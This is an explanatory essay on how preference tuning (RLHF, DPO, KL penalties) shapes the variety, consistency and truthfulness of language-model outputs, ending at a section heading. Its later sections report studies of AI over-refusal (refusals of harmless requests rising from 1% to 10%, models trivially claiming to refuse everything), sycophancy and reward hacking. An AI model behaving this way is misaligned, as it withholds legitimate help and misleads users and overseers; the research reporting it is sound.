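$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

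Putting this back into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal solution. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the same identity to measure a model's shortfall in *J*, which is exactly β times the divergence from π*.

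The solution looks like the softmax, with β in the place of the temperature and the old probabilities as weights. For any two answers, *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\times e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

DPO uses this cancellation to do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π*(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Nobody can compute *Z* in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a given request, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The chance that a person prefers *y*<sub>1</sub> therefore becomes

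$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\right)}$$

which contains only the two language models' own probabilities. DPO adjusts the model until this expression fits the recorded choices as well as possible. If people's choices really follow the Bradley–Terry model, the target is the same π*, so results about the optimum apply to DPO as well as RLHF.

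### A false answer becomes rare but not impossible

An exponential is never zero, so as long as rewards are finite and β is above zero, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. The reference model could give any text, because the softmax gives every token some probability.

Suppose the reference model gives a true answer 60% of the time, one false answer 30% of the time, and another false answer 10% of the time. In one version of the training, the true answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. In another, the raters mistakenly give the 1 to the more common false answer. The last row gives the chance that two independent requests get different answers.

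| | Reference | True answer rewarded, β = 1 | True answer rewarded, β = 0.1 | Falsehood rewarded, β = 1 | Falsehood rewarded, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 60% | 80.3% | 99.997% | 39.6% | 0.009% |
| First falsehood | 30% | 14.8% | 0.002% | 53.8% | 99.989% |
| Second falsehood | 10% | 4.9% | 0.0008% | 6.6% | 0.002% |
| Two requests differ | 54% | 33% | 0.006% | 55% | 0.02% |

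With the right reward, false answers fall from 40% to about 20% at β = 1 and to about 0.003% at β = 0.1, or 30 in a million requests. A single user would almost never see one at that rate, but a service with a hundred million such requests a day would still give about 3,000 false answers daily.

In theory, a surprisingly small lead in reward for the true answer can make wrong answers very rare. Reducing their rate from 40% to one in a million takes a lead of 13.4 times β, and reducing it to one in a billion takes 20.3 times β, but no finite lead reduces it to zero.

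When the raters reward the falsehood, the same arithmetic shows that the tuned model will almost certainly give it at β = 0.1, so a user who asks twice will nearly always see the same wrong answer both times. At β = 1, the mistaken reward leaves the answers slightly more varied than before, because it makes a less common answer roughly as likely as the most common one. So tuning doesn't always reduce variation, even at the optimum.

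### Equally good answers keep varying

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential in the ratio is 1, so their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the reference model, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model, when asked how to descale a kettle, suggests vinegar 60% of the time, citric acid 30% and bleach 10%. Vinegar and citric acid both earn a reward of 1, and bleach earns less. As β shrinks, the probability of bleach approaches zero, but vinegar remains twice as likely as citric acid. Two people who ask will then still get different advice about 44% of the time.

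The same applies to wording. Each answer in the table above stands for all the ways of phrasing it. If the reward depends only on the content, tuning changes the total probability of each answer but not the relative probabilities of its phrasings. A perfectly tuned model could then give the same answer almost every time and still word it differently on most requests.

Real rewards are seldom exactly equal, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the loss of variety after tuning to "typicality bias", a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. If this bias adds *a* times the logarithm of the reference probability to the reward, the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + *a*/β. With a slight bias of *a* = 0.1, the two-to-one ratio between vinegar and citric acid becomes four to one at β = 0.1 and 2,048 to one at β = 0.01.

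Disagreement among raters has a similar effect. Slocum and colleagues show that if a share *p* of raters prefer one of two answers, the optimum gives that answer a probability proportional to π<sub>ref</sub> × *p*<sup>1/β</sup>. This follows from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between the two answers' rewards is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and raters split 80 to 20, the odds at β = 0.1 are 4<sup>10</sup> to one, so the minority's answer appears about once in a million requests. A 51 to 49 split becomes 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

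Slocum and colleagues count this as a defect, since a model asked about income inequality ought to reflect the range of views in the population. But it helps somebody who wants a contract summary to come out the same way twice. They concede that exaggerating the majority can help when the minority votes are mostly noise. In the preference data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time.

The KL penalty rewards both spread (entropy) and text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Slocum and colleagues weight the two separately, with α on spread and β on likelihood. The new optimum is the old one raised to the power β/α and rescaled. They set α above β to restore variety, but a developer who wanted steadier answers could set β above α. With β/α = 10, vinegar would be 1,024 times as likely as citric acid, though both earn the same reward. The fixed ratio between equally good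 answers is thus a property of the standard objective. A different objective would remove most of the variation between them, but it would not in itself favour true answers over false ones.

### The case that the objective itself produces collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, without a penalty, the model that maximizes reward always gives a highest-reward answer. If 51% of raters prefer one answer to another, the model gives that one every time. All the variety in an ideally tuned model therefore comes from the penalty.

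GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalty often preserves very little. They find that under common settings, even a model trained perfectly, with unlimited computing power and good data, would concentrate on one kind of answer. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better answer ends up more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other. If two good answers have equal rewards but the reference model strongly favours one, the trained model keeps that imbalance, and lowering β does not correct it.

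This is consistent with the result that every answer keeps some probability, because GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. An answer with odds of one in 10<sup>43</sup> is still mathematically possible, but a service that had answered a billion requests a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have given it.

In practice, the optimum can be nearly deterministic, so the claim that preference tuning "cannot" remove sampling variation is only technically true. The stronger reasons for doubt are that the nearly certain answer may be false and that the output still varies among equally rated answers.

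Xiao and colleagues describe how the reference model can also cause collapse. At β = 1, the tuned model's preference between two answers is proportional to the reference model's preference multiplied by the raters'. If the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and B 1%, while 80% of raters prefer B, the tuned model still gives A 96% of the time. If the reference model never gives B, no reward can make the tuned model give it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and worry that it makes minority opinions vanish, but in this example the tuned model almost always gives the answer that only a minority of raters prefer.

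Lowering β to 0.1 makes B the answer 99.99% of the time. Between these extremes lies a single value at which the two come out equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues give the condition:

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

For A and B, it gives β ≈ 0.30. A strong penalty keeps the reference model's habits and a weak one exaggerates the raters' majority preference, so a developer who adjusts only β will often replace one lopsided result with the other.

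Xiao and colleagues also tested how unevenly a real reference model divides probability between two answers. They drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and found that one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible. The probability of a text is a product with one factor per token, so a longer text is nearly always far less likely than a shorter one. If so, the imbalance is partly due to the specific texts being compared, and it may be much milder between their meanings.

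### Training without the penalty

Some developers drop the penalty altogether, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mathematics then no longer determines how the model should divide its probability among correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model that always gives the same correct answer scores exactly as well as one that spreads its probability over every correct answer.

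When several answers are correct, the course of training determines which one the model comes to favor. At each step, the training program samples a batch of answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common correct answer appears in the batch more often, so its probability rises more, which makes it more common still. With 16 answers in a batch, a correct answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of batches. In the rest, its probability falls as those of the other correct answers rise. Lochab and colleagues reproduced this effect in a toy model with three correct outputs. Even when all three started out equally likely, chance differences in the early batches grew until one output dominated.

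Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find the same tendency without any sampling noise. In their idealized version, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where *a* is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same *a*, but the more likely one has the larger *p*, so it pulls ahead. Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable. Their theorem, however, covers the reward term alone, and they acknowledge that a KL penalty pushes the other way. With equal rewards the push also fades as wrong answers disappear, because a correct answer then hardly beats the average.

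As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimal model still keeps equally rewarded correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, but when β is exactly zero, any proportions are optimal. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps β vanishing but positive throughout its theory, and states that without this penalty the model collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

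Even with a penalty, training may not reach the distribution the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, the ratio of their probabilities should not have changed. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the untuned model already favoured. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain some of these runs, but any run that settled on 2 contradicted the formula.

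Their own method raises the reward for each less likely good answer just enough to cancel the reference model's preference. In many runs with this method, the model learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. The model, the task and the type of training were the same, so the result depends heavily on how the developers write the reward.

### Rounding differences survive tuning

Preference tuning changes a model's probabilities, and so affects the random draw of tokens. It does not alter how the server does its arithmetic, so a tuned model on an ordinary server still computes slightly different scores when the batch changes, no matter how concentrated its probabilities are.

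Tuning can reduce how often such a difference matters by making near-ties between the top two tokens rarer. Suppose the text reaches a point where one token leads to a true answer and another to a false one, with rewards of 1 and 0. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the gap between the two tokens' scores moves by ten points in favour of the true answer. In the example from Yuan and colleagues in which "know" and "have" changed places, rounding had shifted the gap by about an eighth of a point, which is far too little to reverse a ten-point lead.

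But near-ties are common where both continuations are equally good, and in those cases the standard objective does not change the gap. For example, raters who care about accuracy have no reason to prefer "Queens, New York" to "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace. Tuning can even create ties. In the example with the mistaken raters, the true answer and the false one they reward become equally likely at β = 1.44, although the true answer was twice as likely under the reference model.

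Fewer near-ties mean fewer flips, but the benefit shrinks in long answers. If the risk of divergence is 0.1% per token, halving it lowers the chance that two runs of 2,000 tokens differ from 86% to only 63%. To get that chance below 1%, tuning would have to cut the risk per token by a factor of 200. Batch-invariant kernels fix the problem more directly, because they work whether or not the scores are close.

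### Real training stops short of the optimum

The formula for π* describes the best possible model for a given reward, which no developer has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the result as an idealized calculation that explains the form of the objective. In practice, the training program repeatedly samples answers, scores them and slightly adjusts the model's weights. PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, only approximates the optimum this way.

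In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) study a related problem, in which two models train against each other under the same kind of penalty. They caution that a proof that an ideal set of probabilities exists does not show that any setting of the network's weights produces it, or that training would find such a setting.

A model can also score close to the optimum and still vary far more than the best model does. In the earlier case, where the true answer earns 1 and β is 0.1, the best model gives a false answer 30 times in a million and scores 0.949 on the objective. A model that gives a false answer 1% of the time, 330 times as often, scores 0.944. Training that stopped within about half a percent of the best score could have produced either model. The objective barely penalizes the rare errors that matter most to somebody who needs the same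 correct answer every time.

Changing β also does not move a real model smoothly along the curve the theory predicts. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained models with a range of penalties and compared their final reward with their distance from the starting model. The points did not follow a steady order as the penalty changed, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

The DPO loss may not show that something has gone wrong. It depends only on how the preferred answer in a pair compares with the rejected one, so a change that affects both alike nearly cancels. *ECHO* (2026) traced a collapse in generated text to such a change, a shift in the model's internal state common to preferred and rejected answers. The output broke down once the shift had raised one token above those the untuned model would have chosen, but the model still ranked new pairs of answers well. Across runs,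 better ranking even correlated with worse ratings from an outside judge (−0.78). Penalizing the shift prevented the collapse in training up to three times as long as the base budget.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates two possible causes of too much repetition in a tuned model. It takes the chance that two independent answers from the model match and subtracts the same chance for answers written by people. The difference is the sum of two gaps. The first is between the trained model and π*, which more data and better training may close. The second is between π* and people, which can remain however long training lasts. The equation holds by definition, so it cannot show which gap is larger. If a tuned model repeats itself more than people do, the cause might be its objective or training that fell short of π*.

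## What training experiments show about tuning and variation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both across repeated summaries of one text and across summaries of different texts. They found no meaningful difference on general instruction following, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes.

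In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024), Song, Wang and colleagues compared benchmark scores across repeated samples and noted that alignment can reduce how much the scores vary. But a model can miss different questions each time and still get the same score, so a steady score doesn't mean that its answers are steady.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training, the tuning that follows a model's first training on text, made the model's calibration much worse on multiple-choice exam questions. Calibration is how closely the probability a model gives an answer matches how often such answers are right, and the match had been close before post-training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite newer studies that found current models are often overconfident, sometimes more so after reinforcement learning.

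### Which stage narrows the outputs

Earlier studies attributed the narrowing to different causes depending on the task: DPO, the reward step of RLHF, or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined the stages one by one using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage.

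They took 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, and collected 16 answers per request on 15 sets of tasks at temperature 0.6. Another program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They measured diversity mainly by the average distance between these lists.

Two training paths go through the same three stages. The Think path trains the model to reason at length before answering, and its supervised stage uses about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct path leaves out the reasoning and uses examples from a wider range of sources. Six more models went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the untuned model's diversity.

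| Path | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning did little in the Think path, because supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of the variety. The Instruct path starts from the Think model after its supervised stage, when 38% of the diversity was left. Supervised fine-tuning on the broader examples raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it by 23 points. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced or increased diversity depending on the examples used.

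The models that received only reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity, although they had no KL penalty and theory predicts that such training tends to settle on one correct answer. But they also improved little, at least in mathematics. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the untuned model and 93% for the finished Think model. On the same problems, the reinforcement stage of the Instruct path removed 37% of the untuned model's diversity, so the predicted loss of diversity does occur where one solution method dominates.

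The Think model's short stories became more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. The average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This fits the prediction that a tuned model can settle on one answer and still phrase it in many ways. A word-by-word comparison of two outputs might show more differences than before.

Closeness on the main measure doesn't guarantee agreement either. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the Think path lost 78% of its diversity. Yet a program that checks pairs of answers for contradictions still found more contradiction than agreement. A measure of this kind can easily place "the treatment is safe" and "the treatment is unsafe" close together, because they share a topic and most of their words.

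Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct programs, so nearly all of it came from wrong programs disappearing. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on instructions with checkable constraints, 83% remained.

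Suppressing the Think model's written reasoning did not restore the variety, so users can't undo the narrowing by asking for direct answers. Suppressing it also lowered accuracy by 8% to 32% on tasks with checkable answers.

The two main paths differ in their starting point and answer format as well as in their examples, so the experiment doesn't prove that the examples caused the difference. It also covers a single family of fairly small models.

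### Choosing the examples

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* tests the effect of examples more directly. It takes four small, already tuned chat models and trains them further on people's answers to three large surveys, including the World Values Survey. It then measures how alike two independent answers from the model are and divides that by the same figure for people. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as people do, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

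Three of the four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four had ratios close to 1 on all three surveys. On solutions to programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some tuned models varied more than people did. Training moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

A theorem in the same paper limits the difference between the model's chance of repeating itself and people's to at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. If training reduces that divergence to 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

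The same method can serve somebody who wants less variation. If every example of a request carries one fixed answer, the best possible model under supervised fine-tuning gives that answer with a probability of one. Under the standard preference objective, by contrast, every alternative keeps some probability. (A real model can only approach a probability of one, because of the softmax.)

Fine-tuning may have made the GPT-3.5 model that Atil and colleagues tested steadier, but they suspected the cause was how OpenAI served it. The difference between Claude Haiku 4.5's two services makes that plausible. Separating the two explanations would require running the tuned and untuned models on the same hardware under the same load, which only OpenAI could do with GPT-3.5.

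Training examples that all favor the same side can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They applied supervised fine-tuning to three models, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to a Llama 3.1 model.

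Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, which would suit a developer who wants a steady default. But with more training, they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt described the other value and told them to answer by it. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made it even harder for the models to follow the other value.

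In most of these failures, the model could also no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested value. When Dierking and colleagues trained it on that recognition task alone, much of the lost ability came back and the default answer mostly stayed in place. A model can therefore have a steady default and still follow instructions, but one-sided tuning did not produce both.

### Training for agreement itself

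Preference tuning narrows outputs as a side effect, whereas consistency training aims at agreement. Ordinary training scores answers one at a time, and no single answer can be inconsistent with itself in this sense. Pres and colleagues therefore propose scoring groups of answers together. One version of their objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]\Big]$$

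where θ stands for the model's weights, the *x*'s are related requests and the *y*'s are the model's answers to them. The function φ scores how well the answers fit together, for example 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't. ℒ is an ordinary objective for single answers, and λ sets the weight of consistency.

The related requests can be paraphrases, or the same question from users who state different opinions. If they are copies of one request, the formula rewards repeatable answers.

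#### Two wordings of one question

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) took real questions about jobs and investments and wrote two versions of each that differed only in the asker's stated gender ("I am a boy", "I am a girl"). They asked each version in a new conversation, so earlier messages could not affect the answer.

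In one experiment, researchers trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The reward was higher for answers with high entropy and a small gap in entropy between the two versions. Entropy here depends on how often each symbol occurs in the text.

Before training, the average entropy for job questions was 4.56 for the male version and 4.62 for the female version. Afterwards, it was 4.56 for both. For investment questions, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. But the measure ignores meaning, so a small gap doesn't show that the advice is the same. "Buy gold and sell bonds" and "Buy bonds and sell gold" give opposite advice but have the same entropy because they contain the same letters.

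Training also had little inconsistency to remove. Neither average gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16). Of the 51 individual questions, three had a significant gap before training and two had one afterwards, while chance alone would produce two or three. One of the original three gaps was too large to attribute to chance, and it disappeared after training. But both of the later gaps were on questions that had almost no gap before. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not capture what users mean by consistency, and they did not test whether repeated runs of the same wording agreed.

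#### Descriptions and behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's descriptions of its own behaviour to match that behaviour. In the first experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of biased coins, each with a name and its own chance of heads. For some coins, the model saw only the flips, not their chance of heads, and it did poorly when asked to state that chance.

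Further training rewarded the model for stating chances that predicted its own flips. On coins left out of this training, the R² between the stated chances and the flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average every time. The flips stayed random, so the training improved the model's description of its variation without removing any of it.

In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote rules for when it would refuse a request, and an outside model used those rules to write new requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training on the descriptions. A variant that changed the behaviour instead cut the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless everyday requests from 1% to 10%.

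Models could easily achieve agreement in useless ways. They often drifted toward claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which hardly any behaviour contradicts. A model that claims to refuse everything and then does so is also perfectly consistent. To rule out such solutions, the researchers had to penalise unnecessary refusals separately and add other restrictions.

### From narrower to truer

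A model's answers can become less varied without becoming more likely to be true. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on all of them, without selecting among them. Each round leaves the expected probability of every answer roughly unchanged, but the actual probabilities shift by chance. Under fairly general conditions, these shifts reduce the spread of the model's answers on average.

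Suppose a model gives a true answer 70% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, and a round of training is equally likely to move the 70% to 80% or to 60%. The chance that two requests get different answers goes from 42% to either 32% or 48%, which averages 40%. If such training continued until only one answer was left, that answer would be false in about 30% of training runs. The model would then give the same answer every time, but its expected accuracy would still be 70%.

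Narrowing onto the answer the model already favours has a different effect, which depends on how often that answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and on every question it gives one of them 70% of the time. If the favoured answer is right on 70 of the questions, random sampling gets 58 right on average, while always giving the favoured answer gets 70. If the favoured answer is right on only 30, sampling averages 42 and always giving the favoured answer gets 30.

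The first of these cases also harms calibration. The original 70% matched how often the favoured answer was right, but the narrowed model gives the same answer with a probability near 100% and is still right 70% of the time. This could contribute to the kind of calibration loss OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Developers can train for calibration directly, but as Pres and colleagues point out, the score then has to compare the model's stated confidence with how often it was right, and the model can't supply that accuracy figure itself.

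Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity and accuracy in the same models. On GSM8K, the Think path became less diverse and more accurate. The finished model's 16 answers varied in meaning about as much as 1.3 distinct answers would, and its accuracy was 93%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the Think path lost 79% of its diversity, and the most common of 16 answers was right less often than a single greedy answer. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling on the misconception. It happened with all their models, so it doesn't show that tuning made them less truthful. It does show that an answer can be the most common one because the error behind it is common.

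#### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A model can be sycophantic every time it is asked. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether consistency training removes this tendency. They trained open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured whether the fault grew or shrank.

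To make a model sycophantic, researchers trained it on arithmetic conversations in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. They then tested it with wrong answers, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs.

One of the seven methods comes close to training for repeatability. The model writes three answers to a request and learns to reproduce the one with the highest average probability per token. This raised sycophancy by 4.2 percentage points on average, though it reduced it in 15% of the 27 runs. Training the model on its greedy answer, with no choice among candidates, left sycophancy about the same (−0.7 points). Africa and Mani conclude that the selection step causes the increase.

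Consistency training did help with other faults. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, in 63% of 175 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is erratic and takes many forms, so training for consistency tends to disrupt it. Their sycophantic models praised the user in nearly the same form every time, which gave the training a stable pattern to reinforce.

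The results probably overstate the risk for ordinary chat models. Sycophancy grew by 19.8 points in the untuned Llama models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier work that applied two of the methods to normally aligned models had better results, because those models usually answered correctly when the prompt had no misleading hint, and consistency training taught them to give the same answer when it had one.

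#### A second objective

Pres and colleagues cite the sycophancy result to argue for consistency training. They would generally keep ℒ in the objective and tie it to correct data or an external reward, because training for agreement alone can produce trivial solutions.

A question with two possible answers shows why. If the model gives the right one with probability *p*, two of its answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Scored for consistency alone, a model that is always wrong gets 0, the highest possible score, while one that is right 90% of the time gets −0.18. If ℒ is the probability of a right answer, the total becomes

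$$p-2\lambda\,p(1-p)$$

The highest score now goes to a model that is always right, but training moves in small steps and gets there only if each step raises the total. With λ = 1, lowering *p* raises the total whenever *p* is below 25%, so a model that starts out right 20% of the time would end up always wrong. This does not happen when λ is 0.5 or less. Adding some ground truth is therefore not always enough. On questions the model usually gets wrong, the relative weight of the two terms determines whether training makes it more or less accurate.

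In the formula, ℒ can also be a penalty for moving away from a reference model. That penalty would limit drift but would not provide ground truth.

### Requests unlike the training data

Supervised fine-tuning can make one answer certain for requests in the training data, but its effect on other requests depends on how the model generalizes. Dierking and colleagues left all questions about work and family out of their training data, yet the side they trained the models to take became just as dominant on those topics. The models also favored that side when answering in their own words, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions. A developer who fixes one kind of answer may therefore change others unintentionally.

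Self-CTRL's gains also carried over to kinds of request that the researchers had left out of training. They did not test requests designed to break the match between rule and behaviour, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviours. Even common behaviours had to appear often enough in the training data. Another model they tried, Qwen3-8B, complied with so many requests that the data contained few refusals, so a vague rule about refusing could score as well as a precise one.

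Small samples limit what these experiments can establish about rare answers. Sixteen matching answers are enough to show that a model's output has become less varied, but a sample of that size would usually miss a deviation that occurs 1% of the time.

Model size may matter too. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training mostly reduced reward hacking in models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but increased it in models of 70 billion. They ran each setting only once at the larger size and call that result exploratory. Outside researchers can't repeat the Olmo comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because it requires a copy of the model from each stage of training.

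## Why a fixed answer can still be false

With random sampling off, a model returns the text it scores highest, or something close to it, and that text may be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

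A model with no information about somebody's birthday might give each date a probability of about 0.27%. If one date is slightly more probable than the rest, greedy decoding returns it every time, and that date is wrong for about 364 people in 365. Random draws would be wrong just as often, but they would give a different date on most requests, so a user who asked twice could see that the model was guessing.

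Models can repeat a false answer even with sampling on. In 2025, several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude, claimed that there is a seahorse emoji, which has never existed. Theia Vogel, quoted on the blog duncan.dev, suggests that many people in the training data believe in it too. Models may also generalize from the many other sea animals that do have an emoji. The blog's author got the same false answer from GPT-5. The rest of the reply can be unstable. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes ChatGPT switching between yes and no within one answer, while Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that there isn't one.

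Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often models repeat the same wrong answer to trivia and science questions. For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They compared nine models from the now-old Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The study did not establish the cause, but Tan and colleagues suspect common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised fine-tuning.

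### Facts that appear once in the training data

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presents a theorem that errors would arise even if every training document were true. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn a rule for comparing numbers and apply it to two it has never seen together, but there is no rule it could learn for working out what the stranger ate.

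The theorem starts from a count. Suppose the training text contains ten statements of this kind. One fact appears four times, another three times, and three more appear once each. Three of the ten statements are therefore facts that appear only once. A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, takes that share, 30%, as the chance that the next such statement will be a fact missing from the training text. (Ten statements are too few for a good estimate, but the method is the same for a billion.)

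A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to those new facts. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up about the same share of natural text. In the example, about 30% of a calibrated model's output must be statements that weren't in its training data. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the vastly more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

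Their bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\; M-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where *M* is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, *F* is the number of facts, *H* is the number of similar false statements, and *n* is the number of training documents. The bound also requires that no unseen fact is much likelier than the others. Suppose *M* is 20%, there are ten million possible falsehoods for each fact, and the model has trained on a million documents. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time when it generates statements of this kind. With a miscalibration of 15 percentage points, the guaranteed minimum drops to 4.3%.

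This version of the bound is useless for birthdays because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone subtracts 82 points. Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 with a version that subtracts 2/364, about half a point, and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. With 100 million training examples, 20% of them seen once, the new bound implies that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18.0%. They also show that a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% is possible, so the bound is nearly as tight as possible.

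The theorem in the 2023 paper is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable, because later tuning can trade some calibration for fewer errors. The theorem does not explain invented references, since the title of a real article usually appears in many places. It also does not explain false statements in the summary of a supplied document, because software could in principle compare the summary with its source.

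*Innovation* (2026), a later paper that builds on this framework, points out that a fact here is anything the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, and a mistake on Wikipedia counts as a fact. The theorem doesn't cover widely shared errors, such as the belief that a seahorse emoji exists.

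### From writing statements to judging them

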